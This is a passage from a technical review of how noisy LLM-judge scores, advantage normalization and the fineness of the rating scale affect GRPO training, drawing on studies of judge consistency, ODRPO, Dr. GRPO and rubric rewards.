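If one response deserves a 5 and the other seven deserve a 4, an accurate judge gives those scores, and the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether the 5 is correct or an error. It is more likely to be correct when more responses deserve a 5. Suppose the judge always recognizes a response that deserves a 5, but also gives a 5 to 10 per cent of those that deserve a 4. If 2 per cent of responses deserve a 5, only 17 per cent of the 5s are correct, compared with 53 per cent if 10 per cent of responses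 deserve one.

### How noisy are judges?

An error rate of 10 per cent is roughly realistic for some judges. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, ran the same judge twice on the same input and found that 6 to 9 per cent of verdicts flipped. The judge in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) was more consistent. It scored ten pieces of reasoning ten times each, and its verdicts on rubric criteria agreed 98.3 per cent of the time. But even small error rates add up over a checklist. Scoring eight responses on seven criteria each takes 56 verdicts. If each verdict independently departs from its usual value 1 per cent of the time, 43 per cent of groups contain at least one error.

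Scoring the same response repeatedly with the same prompt shows only part of the noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that agreement between such runs measures the randomness of the judge's output, not its sensitivity to how its instructions are worded. The wording of the response matters too, because eight equally good responses to a prompt are never worded identically.

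Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured both kinds of noise on travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. They wrote 60 plans of high, medium or low quality and made 55 versions of each that changed only the presentation, such as the order in which the travellers appeared. Three judges (Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored every version from 1 to 10, and also scored each original plan five times. The judges always chose the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness.

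For the high- and medium-quality plans, the average variance between exact repeats was 0.22 to 0.62, depending on the number of travellers. Between the reworded versions it was 0.59 to 1.28, or a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.1 marks. Gemini always gave identical inputs the same score, but changing the order of the travellers in one plan raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5. A perfectly repeatable judge can therefore still score equally good responses differently. If whole-number marks had this much noise, a group of eight equally good plans would almost never tie, and its scores would usually spread over several marks, as in an ordinary group.

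Yes/no criteria did not remove the problem. For plans with eight travellers, the variance of Gemini's scores between versions was 1.57 for a single overall mark, 2.22 for a weighted yes/no checklist and 0.82 for a weighted sum of five graded marks. Zheng and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on each of these rewards. On their main measure of plan quality, the model scored 6.17 before this training, 6.28 after training with the checklist, 6.31 with the graded marks and 6.50 with the overall mark. The graded marks, the steadiest reward, barely beat the checklist, the least steady, so stability alone did not decide the outcome. Their own reward, which judges each traveller's satisfaction separately and fixes the travellers' weights in advance, reached 7.07.

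The effect on GRPO depends on how large the noise is relative to the true differences within a group. Zheng and colleagues define a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as the variance of the true rewards within a group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. For a response whose true reward lies one standard deviation from the group mean, and errors that are independent and normally distributed, they show that

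$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With groups of eight, a ratio of 1 gives the right sign 86 per cent of the time, so training pushes one such response in seven the wrong way. A ratio of 4 gives 98 per cent. Responses closer to the mean fare worse. Zheng and colleagues did not measure the ratio itself, because their 55 versions of a plan differ in presentation and not in quality.

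In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write a group of eight responses, as in GRPO, to each of 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge then scored every response 16 times from 1 to 10. They measured how closely the 16 passes agreed in ranking the eight responses with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings don't agree at all and 1 when they are identical. The median was 0.614, well below the 0.9 they suggest for stable training.

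A W of 0.614 over 16 passes corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.59 between any two passes. If we treat ranks like scores, about 59 per cent of the variance within the median group is stable and 41 per cent is noise, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.4. By the formula, the sign is right about 90 per cent of the time for a response one standard deviation from the mean, but only 63 per cent of the time for a response a quarter of a standard deviation away.

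This is a rough estimate for one judge. W can also be low because the eight responses were about equally good, which leaves even a fairly precise judge with little to rank. Some of the noise probably also came from the instructions, which told the judge to give the lowest score to any response that violated a basic requirement. A different verdict on one requirement could therefore move the score from near the top of the scale to the bottom.

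### Splitting the scale into thresholds

Patel and colleagues propose a different way to compute advantages from noisy marks, called Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization (ODRPO). It turns a mark into a series of yes/no questions: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to the top mark $K$? The software computes an advantage for each threshold and adds them up:

$$A_i = \sum_{m=2}^{K} w_m\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[r_i \ge m] - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

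Here $\mathbb{1}[r_i \ge m]$ is 1 if response *i* reaches threshold $m$ and 0 if not, $\mu_m$ is the share of the group that reaches it, $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of these zeros and ones, and $w_m$ is a weight. A threshold contributes nothing if all the responses reach it or if none do.

ODRPO is meant to keep one mistaken score from distorting the rest of the group. Suppose four responses deserve a 9 and four deserve an 8, but the judge mistakenly gives one of the second four a 1. Without the mistake, standard GRPO would give the 9s an advantage 2.0 higher than the 8s. The 1 inflates the standard deviation and shrinks this lead to 0.39. With ODRPO and equal threshold weights, the lead stays at 2.0 because four of the eight responses still reach 9. However, the response given a 1 fails eight thresholds in a row and gets an advantage of −19.5. Patel and colleagues limit such extremes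 by rescaling the advantages over the whole batch, and one of their weighting schemes gives less weight to thresholds below the group's median.

None of this helps a group with seven 4s and one 5 if the thresholds are weighted equally. Only the threshold at 5 separates the responses, so the advantages before the rescaling are +2.65 and −0.38, as in standard GRPO. The weights that Patel and colleagues recommend reduce the effect because they favour thresholds that about half the group reaches. With these weights, a lone response's advantage at a given threshold is 1.29 times that of a response in an evenly split group, down from 2.65 times.

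In training, the gains over GRPO were small. Across three benchmarks (factual accuracy, general helpfulness and following instructions), the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 46.9 per cent with GRPO and 47.5 or 48.1 per cent with the two weighting schemes. A four-billion-parameter model improved from 44.2 to 44.8 or 44.9 per cent. The results tables list one value per method and no spread between training runs, so differences this small could be chance. The largest improvement in the abstract, 14.8 per cent, is relative to MaxRL (a method that divides by the group's mean reward), not GRPO. With equal weights ODRPO scored 47.8 per cent, about the same as with the special weights, so these results give little reason to think that shrinking one-step differences produced the gain.

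### Judging each response several times

Judging each response $M$ times independently and averaging the scores divides the random part of the variance by $M$, as Zheng and colleagues note. With four calls, the ratio of 1.4 estimated from Patel and colleagues' data would rise to about 5.7. The chance of the right sign would rise from 90 to 99 per cent for a response one standard deviation from the mean, and from 63 to 74 per cent for one a quarter of a standard deviation away. This would take 32 judge calls per prompt instead of eight, and a judge call often costs more than generating the response, according to Patel and colleagues.

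Averaging more calls doesn't remove systematic errors, because it only brings the result closer to the judge's average score, which may be wrong. Repeating the call doesn't help with a judge like Gemini in the travel study, which returns the same score for the same input every time. To average out its sensitivity to presentation, a developer would have to reword the response or the instructions between calls. Adding different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the three best judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, at several times the cost, because the judges tended to fail on the same cases.

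Averaging also interacts badly with the division by the standard deviation. Take eight equally good responses again, each with a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken 5 on every call. The average of several calls can take fractional values such as 4.2, so exact ties become rarer. The remaining differences are smaller, but the division scales them back up to full size. A majority vote keeps the marks whole and restores the ties:

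| Judge calls per response | Groups with a false signal, averaged marks | Groups with a false signal, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 3 | 92% | 20% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 7% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 0.7% |

Voting hides real differences smaller than a step, which averaging would gradually reveal. It also does not help with responses on a rounding boundary, where each call is equally likely to return either score. Averaging is the better choice if most groups contain real differences, and voting is better if most contain equally good responses.

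In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 calls to match the 50-call verdict 95 per cent of the time, and 15 for the most variable questions. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so pairs with clearer differences should need fewer calls.

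In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) combined repeated scoring with criteria written for each task. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of judges, by 13.5 points to 85.8 per cent. Part of the gain came from the criteria, which cost almost nothing, and small judges benefited most from repeated scoring.

It is less clear whether better verdicts lead to a better model. Patel and colleagues trained with 1, 8, 16 and 32 judge calls per response, using the most frequent mark as the reward. With MaxRL, the model's win rate against its untrained version rose from 53.2 per cent with one call to 54.6 per cent with 16, then dipped with 32. MaxRL does not magnify one-step differences. In a group of seven 4s and one 5, it gives each 4 an advantage of −0.03 and the 5 an advantage of +0.21. Standard GRPO might therefore gain more from voting than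 MaxRL did, but Patel and colleagues did not run that comparison.

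## Does it help to stop dividing by the standard deviation?

Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns a one-step difference into an advantage of 2.65, so an obvious remedy is to divide by something else, or not at all. The alternatives all fit one formula,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

and differ only in the divisor $s$. Standard GRPO uses the group's own standard deviation $\sigma$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set $s$ to 1, which leaves only the subtraction of the group mean. They call their method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Another option is a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, so that all the prompts in a training step share one divisor. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists this as two-step normalization. A developer can also keep the group's standard deviation but put a floor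 $c$ under it, so that $s = \max(\sigma, c)$.

Take the five-point scale again, mapped to 0 to 1, so that one step is 0.25. Seven 4s and one 5 become seven rewards of 0.75 and one of 1, with a mean of 0.78. Without division, the 5 gets +0.22 and each 4 gets −0.03. The table compares this group with three others, assuming a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.25 and a floor of 0.2. Each cell gives the advantages of the higher and the lower responses:

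| Group of eight | Group's own deviation | Mean only | Batch-wide deviation | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 5, seven 4s | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.22, −0.03 | +0.88, −0.13 | +1.09, −0.16 |
| One 5, seven 1s | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.88, −0.13 | +3.50, −0.50 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| Four 5s, four 1s | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.50, −0.50 | +2.00, −2.00 | +1.00, −1.00 |
| Eight 4s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signs and the order of the responses within each group are the same in every column. If the judge gives an undeserved 5, the update still favours that response. The divisor only changes how much a group counts relative to other groups, and tied groups get zero advantage whatever the divisor.

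With the division, the group split evenly between 5s and 1s counts 1.5 times as much in the update as the group with one 5 and seven 4s. Without it, the first group counts about nine times as much, so prompts with wide score ranges dominate. This makes sense if the aim is to raise the average score, because without the division the expected update is proportional to the gradient of the mean reward. But a wide range can also come from a judge that scores that prompt erratically.

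### The scale of the scores now matters

Standard GRPO gives the same advantages whether the marks run from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1. Without the division, every advantage is four times smaller on the 0-to-1 scale. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks advantages by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of eight and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. For a group with one 5 and seven 4s, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the factor is 12. Li and colleagues note in their study of film recommendations that Adam, a common optimizer, largely cancels a uniform change in size. But the KL penalty does not shrink with the advantages, so it becomes relatively stronger.

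Checklists have a similar problem. Missing an Important criterion lowers the score by 0.7/5.2, or 0.13, on the sodium bicarbonate checklist from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and by half as much on a checklist with twice the total weight. Standard GRPO cancels this difference by dividing by the standard deviation. With mean subtraction alone, prompts with long checklists tend to influence training less, which may not be what the developer wants.

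A batch-wide divisor removes the dependence on a common unit, but it can also magnify small differences. Suppose all responses tie in nine of every ten groups, and in each remaining group one response scores one step below the other seven. If the software subtracts the group means before computing the batch-wide deviation, that deviation is 0.026, and each low response gets an advantage of −8.4, compared with −2.65 under standard GRPO. A saturated rubric produces such batches. A floor of 0.2 on the divisor would make the advantage −1.09, but the developer has to choose the floor in the units of the reward.

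### Right-or-wrong rewards

When rewards are exact and either 0 or 1, the choice of divisor makes little difference in most experiments. Dropping the division changes the relative weight of two mixed groups of eight by a factor of at most 1.51, according to the bound from the recommender study.

The weights differ more in large groups, where rare successes produce a mixed group more often. Bay and Yearick show that in the limit of large groups GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate on a prompt, while Dr. GRPO maximizes $p$. The slope of the first function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO gives a small improvement at a success rate of 1 per cent about five times as much weight as an equal improvement at 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues call this a "question-level difficulty bias". Whether it is a fault depends on whether the developer wants the highest average success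 rate or more progress on problems the model rarely solves.

In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the standard deviation of a minibatch (part of a batch), and not normalizing. It reported no significant difference in test results or growth in response length, and chose the minibatch version. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model solved 52.6 per cent of school mathematics problems after 80 steps of standard GRPO, and 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs of Dr. GRPO, a lead no larger than the spread between runs. Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by response length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

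In *Part I*, a comparison of training techniques on mathematics, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did find that training was more stable and effective without the division on easy problems, where most answers in a group are right. But in this test they subtracted the mean of the whole batch instead of the group mean, so a tied group no longer gets zero: if all eight answers are correct, the update favours all eight. For general use, they recommend subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

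### A noisy continuous reward

Dropping the division helped more when the reward was noisy. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from chatbot conversations, with eight responses per prompt. Athene-RM-8B, a model trained to predict human preferences, gave each response a continuous quality score. In some runs, the researchers multiplied this score by a measure of how much the response differed from the others in its group, in either four-word sequences or meaning.

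They trained with each reward twice, once with the division and once without. GPT-4o judged the win rates below, and the last column counts the answers with different meanings that a model gives to the same prompt:

| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
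| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × different wording | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × different meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Eight of the nine scores rose without division by the standard deviation. In mathematics, where a program checked the answers, removing the division had almost no effect on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its average accuracy on four competition benchmarks was 23.4 per cent with the division and 23.5 without, and it solved about 53.4 per cent of problems at least once in 128 attempts either way.

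Each setting was trained only once, and the Arena-Hard scores are uncertain by about three to four points either way, so the individual gains are less certain than their overall direction. The chat runs also had a KL penalty with a fixed weight of 0.001. Removing the division may have changed the balance between this penalty and the reward, which could explain part of the gain.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to noise in the rewards. The variance within a group is roughly the variance of the true scores plus that of the judge's errors, and dividing by $\sigma$ gives every group the same total variance, even if most of it is error. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 marks, and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 marks in one group and 1.5 in another. Errors then make up 80 per cent of the variance in the narrow group and 10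 per cent in the wide one. Dividing by $\sigma$ makes both groups count equally, so errors make up 45 per cent of the combined squared advantages. Without the division, the wide group counts eight times as much as the narrow one, and the share of errors falls to 18 per cent.

This argument assumes that the judge is about equally noisy on every prompt. Suppose the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 marks in each of two groups, while the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 marks in one and 1.5 in the other. Dropping the division would then raise the share of the variance in the advantages that comes from errors from 89 to 95 per cent. A developer can check the assumption by scoring the same responses several times and comparing the variance of the errors across prompts.

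### Rewards on a fine grid

In the recommender study, dividing by the group's standard deviation caused trouble in some runs and helped in others. The model wrote eight lists of twenty films per request, and the software computed advantages separately for each position. The fractional reward was the share of a request's $n$ users who had named the film. Li and colleagues prove that, with this reward, the division can amplify a single vote $n$-fold.

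In the Llama run whose KL divergence reached 47 with this reward, responses also grew from 150 to more than 400 tokens. A run with the same division but a 0/1 reward stayed stable. A run with the fractional reward and a batch-wide divisor was mostly stable and kept improving up to step 1,500, though its KL divergence temporarily spiked to as high as 10.6.

On a two-billion-parameter Qwen model with a control on list length, dividing by the group's own standard deviation produced lists containing 22.5 per cent of the films users had named, compared with 22.0 per cent for a batch-wide divisor. With a 0/1 reward for any film that at least one user had named, the figures were 22.5 per cent for the group's deviation and 21.8 per cent for the batch-wide divisor. The group deviation's advantage with the 0/1 reward disappeared on the four- and nine-billion-parameter models, and on an eight-billion-parameter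 Llama model the batch-wide divisor did better by 0.45 points.

Another set of runs varied the fineness of the reward more directly. Li and colleagues averaged the 0/1 verdicts of one, two, four or all the users who had answered a request, and divided either by the group's deviation or by a constant. A constant divisor is mean subtraction in different units. These are the shares of users' films found on validation data, averaged over two or three runs:

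| Users averaged in the reward | Constant divisor | Group's own deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| All | 24.9% | 23.7% |

With a 0/1 reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation was slightly better. With the finest reward, it was 1.2 points worse, although averaging over more users should have made the reward more accurate. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the division magnifies the smaller steps. These runs sampled requests in proportion to the number of users who had answered, so requests with many users, which have the finest steps, came up often. The Qwen runs in which the fractional reward matched the 0/1 reward sampled all requests equally often.

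### Which divisor suits rubric scores?

Neither the diversity study nor the recommender study tests coarse rubric scores directly. Athene's scores are continuous and rarely tie, and the recommender rewards count users' votes, not a judge's marks. The proof about fractional rewards still applies to rubrics, because it concerns only the size of a step. The division can amplify a one-step difference 4 times as much as it amplifies a lone success among failures on a five-point scale, and 9 times as much on a ten-point scale. The factor is 52 on the sodium bicarbonate checklist, because a response that misses only an Important criterion scores 0.1/5.2 more than one that misses only the Pitfall.

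The effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on how widely that deviation varies between groups. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) measured this variation in simulated control tasks, which have graded rewards. In two of them, the 95th percentile of the groups' deviations was about three times the 5th, and dividing by the deviation changed the mean score by no more than 0.003. In a short version of a pendulum task, where the returns from some starting positions barely varied, training with the division fell behind training without it. Developers can log the same percentiles for rubric rewards before changing the formula.

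If standard deviations vary widely between groups and the judge is about equally noisy on all prompts, the evidence favours subtracting the mean without dividing, or using a batch-wide divisor. A batch-wide divisor suits rewards whose overall scale changes between batches, provided most groups don't have tied scores. A floor on each group's divisor would limit how much noise is magnified without letting the groups with the widest spreads dominate. However, the support for a floor is arithmetic rather than experimental, because the constant in the recommender study (0.0001) was far too small to act as a floor.

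Dividing by the group's own standard deviation is reasonable for exact 0/1 rewards, and when a small difference in reward reflects something important. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example from tool use, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model used the right format 76 per cent of the time after standard GRPO and never after GRPO without the division. Its accuracy was nearly the same (30.2 and 29.3 per cent). A model could similarly fail to learn a rubric criterion with a small weight if the other criteria produce much larger differences in reward.

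## Is a finer scale better?

Changing the divisor leaves tied groups tied. A finer scale can break some ties, because two responses that both earn a 4 out of 5 might earn 74 and 81 out of 100. But some of the new differences will be the judge's errors. A coarse scale rounds away small errors along with small differences in quality, so the best scale depends on how accurate the judge is.

Take again a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.23 marks on a five-point scale. The table shows how it scores eight responses that all have a true quality of 4.2, and how it ranks two responses with true qualities of 4.4 and 4.0:

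| Step between marks | Eight equal responses: groups with a false signal | Unequal pair: better response ahead | Unequal pair: tied | Unequal pair: better response behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mark | 57% | 34% | 65% | 1% |
| Half a mark | 99% | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| None (continuous score) | 100% | 89% | 0% | 11% |

A continuous score never ties, so it always ranks the eight equal responses, and standard GRPO turns that ranking into full-sized advantages. With whole marks, 43 per cent of these groups tie, as they should, but whole marks also hide the real difference in about two-thirds of the unequal pairs. Half marks put the better response ahead twice as often as whole marks do, but they also reverse more pairs and produce a false signal in nearly every group of equal responses.

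### How much error does rounding add?

When the scores in a group spread over several marks, rounding acts like a second source of error. If the marks are a distance $d$ apart, the rounding error lies anywhere between $-d/2$ and $d/2$ with about equal probability, and its variance is $d^2/12$. The total error is then roughly

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \frac{d^2}{12}$$

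A finer scale reduces only the second term, the rounding error, so it stops helping once that term is small compared with the judge's own errors. In the travel-plan study by Zheng and colleagues, scores for equally good plans had a standard deviation of about one mark on a scale from 1 to 10. Rounding to whole marks adds 1/12 to a variance of 1, or 8 per cent. Marking in tenths would remove almost all of that 8 per cent. Rounding to five evenly spaced marks over the same range, 2.25 apart, would add 42 per cent.

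Suppose also that the true scores within a group have a variance of 1.4, which gives about the signal-to-noise ratio estimated from Patel and colleagues' data. For a response one standard deviation from the group mean, the advantage has the right sign about 86 per cent of the time with five marks, 89 per cent with ten and 90 per cent with a continuous score. With a judge this noisy, going from five marks to ten helps a little, but a finer scale adds hardly any further benefit.

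For the eight equal responses in the table, whole marks reduce the average squared advantage under standard GRPO to 57 per cent of its value with a continuous score, because tied groups contribute nothing. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, whole marks increase it to about 1.7 times the continuous value, because rounding removes most errors but turns each one that crosses a boundary into a full mark. By this calculation, a coarse scale protects equal responses from noise only if the software also does this division.

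### Judges use only part of a long scale

A finer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra values. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 responses in several formats, including accept or reject, 1 to 5, and 0 to 100. The judges were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, and each always gave its most probable answer. On the 0-to-100 scale, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and 75 to 99.6 per cent of its scores were multiples of five.

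Even the count of 33 to 37 flatters the scale, because it treats a value that the judge used twice like one it used thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculated how many equally used levels would produce the same number of ties:

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_v p(v)^2}$$

The sum is the expected tie rate, so a rate of one in five corresponds to five levels. These are the ranges over the three judges:

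| Format | Chance that two responses tie | Equivalent number of levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The 0-to-100 scale offers twenty times as many values as the 1-to-5 scale but separates responses only two to three times as finely. The gain could be even smaller in GRPO. Gondara and colleagues had about four responses per prompt from several models, whereas the responses in a GRPO group all come from one model and are probably more alike. The figures also apply only to judges that print a single mark. Continuous scores can be computed from the probabilities a judge assigns to the possible marks. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), runs with such scores reached a higher training reward earlier.

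Some judges use only a few of the available values. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar-exam essays in half points. It gave only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5, to 15 essays that other examiners had also marked, although its written justifications were coherent legal analyses. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that one judge may use all five values of a five-point scale while another effectively uses three.

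A longer scale doesn't help much when most scores crowd towards the top. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that preferred responses often scored above 8 on a 1-to-10 scale and that rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Han and colleagues' prompted judge gave almost every plan full marks, even though it could score in tenths of a point. Such a judge needs stricter or more discriminating criteria.

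### Does a longer scale make the judge less reliable?

The evidence for finer scales is mixed, partly because the usual measures of agreement depend on the length of the scale. In *PersistBench* (2026), three judges agreed exactly on 40 per cent of 30 samples with a five-point scale and on 6.7 per cent with a nine-point scale. Much of that fall is expected because a nine-point scale has more neighbouring values on which two judges can differ. Relative to the length of the scale, the spread between the judges rose only from 0.073 to 0.096.

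*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed most closely with people on a 0-to-5 scale. Gondara and colleagues found the 0-to-100 scale best, but they compared their judges' scores with GPT-4's rather than with human ones. On that scale, the judge's top-scoring response was also among those GPT-4 scored highest for 54 to 62 per cent of prompts, compared with 48 to 58 per cent on the 1-to-5 scale and 48 to 51 per cent with accept or reject.

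The ranking of the scales can reverse depending on the statistic. The 0-to-100 scale came first for all three judges under Kendall's $\tau_a$, which gives no credit for a tie when the reference prefers one response. Accept or reject came first for two of them under Kendall's $\tau_b$, which largely discounts ties. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge accepts A and B but rejects C. Then $\tau_b$ is about 0.82 and $\tau_a$ is 0.67, although the judge's scores don't show which response is best. A developer who chose a scale by $\tau_b$ might pick the one with the most ties.

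The numbers on the scale can also change the scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found that shifting the range, with the rest of the judge's instructions unchanged, lowered the normalized average on one benchmark by 7.5 points. A shift that affects all the responses to a prompt equally would cancel out in GRPO, but these changes were uneven. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 24 per cent of scores differed by more than ten points between a five-point scale and a 0-to-100 scale, compared with 5 to 9 per cent on the other five benchmarks. Developers who switch to a finer scale should therefore expect some responses to change rank, as well as fewer ties.

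### Three training experiments

Three studies tested whether coarser or finer scales train better models, and they reached different results. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared True/False verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion of a checklist. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to rate solutions to programming problems and varied the scale of its ratings. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to click on the right part of a screen and varied the number of reward levels.

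| | Zhang and colleagues | Garg and colleagues | Feizi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | A three-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-VL |
| Source of the reward | Judge (Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b) | Known correct answers | Distance of the click from the target |
| Scales compared | True/False or 0 to 10, per criterion | Four values or 0 to 10 | 2, 4, 6 or 8 levels |
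| Algorithm | GRPO | CoRPO, a variant of GRPO | RLOO, a related method |
| Result | Finer scale ahead in 10 of 16 comparisons | Coarser scale ahead, 56% to 37% average accuracy | Almost no difference, 64.8% to 65.2% |

Of the three experiments, only the one by Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, so only it tests the trade-off between ties and judge error.

### Ratings instead of True/False verdicts

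Zhang and colleagues used the medical and science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with eight responses per question. The judge considered one criterion at a time, and the reward was the weighted average of its verdicts or ratings. On the sodium bicarbonate checklist, using ratings instead of verdicts would raise the number of possible rewards from 34 to 513. The larger gpt-oss-120b then graded the trained models on four sets of test questions.

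When the checklist was judged one criterion at a time with True/False verdicts, 26 to 38 per cent of response pairs tied over the first 80 training steps, but only 2.6 to 8.4 per cent of groups tied completely. Ratings therefore mostly had ties among some of a group's responses to break, not ties across the whole group. They lowered the rate of tied pairs in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject, and the rate of completely tied groups in seven.

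The next table shows how far the models trained on ratings led those trained on True/False verdicts, in percentage points. The figures in brackets are the sums of the two standard deviations over repeated runs, and bold type marks the gaps that exceed them:

| Judge and trained model | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.1 (1.3) | −1.1 (1.8) | +2.9 (9.2) | **+3.1 (2.2)** |
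| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | −0.8 (1.3) | +0.2 (1.2) | −0.3 (1.9) | **−1.1 (0.7)** |
| gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.6 (1.7) | +0.5 (1.1) | +1.9 (3.3) | **+1.5 (1.1)** |
| gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-1.7B | **+0.8 (0.7)** | +0.5 (0.9) | **+3.2 (2.1)** | −0.2 (1.8) |

Ratings were ahead in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, by 1.1 points on average, and in three of eight with the weaker Qwen judge. Only five of the 16 gaps exceed the combined deviations: three with the stronger judge, all favouring ratings, and two with the weaker judge, one in each direction. In a further check, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with a judge of the same size did better with ratings on three of four tests, but these are the best scores from each run, with no measure of spread.

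The two prompts differ in the order of the answer as well as the scale. The True/False prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict, whereas the rating prompt lists the score before the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also tested True/False verdicts with the verdict first, and the models trained on them usually did better than those trained with the explanation first. Compared with these verdict-first runs, ratings still lead in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, but in none of eight with the weaker one. Part of the apparent benefit of ratings with the weaker judge may therefore have come from the order of the answer.

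With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings produced better models even though they made the judge less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing verdicts with the consensus of three stronger models. With ratings, gpt-oss-20b was less accurate in all four combinations of model and subject, while the Qwen judge was more accurate in three of the four. One reason for the mismatch between accuracy and training results may be that uniform harshness or leniency lowers a judge's accuracy but cancels out in GRPO.

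The measures also give partial credit to ratings but not to True/False verdicts. A rating that is one point off counts as 90 per cent correct. Consistency is measured the same way, by having the judge score a response twice. A judge that answers 4 and then 6 counts as 80 per cent consistent, while one that answers True and then False counts as completely inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues found ratings more stable in seven of eight combinations, but this is partly a product of the measure.

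Another of their comparisons suggests that many ties need not harm training. When gpt-oss-20b judged the 1.7-billion-parameter model's medical answers without any explanation, the tie rate rose from 35 to 69 per cent and the tied-group rate from 6 to 39 per cent. Yet the trained model scored about the same as when the judge wrote explanations first, with 0.262 compared with 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 compared with 0.321 on RaR-Medicine. The tie rates come from one training run and the scores from several, so they are not exactly matched.

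### Judging all criteria in one call

Scoring eight responses on seven criteria takes 56 calls if each criterion is judged separately, but only eight if the judge sees the whole checklist at once. Zhang and colleagues tried using one call per response with True/False verdicts. The tie rate rose in seven of eight combinations and the tied-group rate in all eight, although the scale had not changed.

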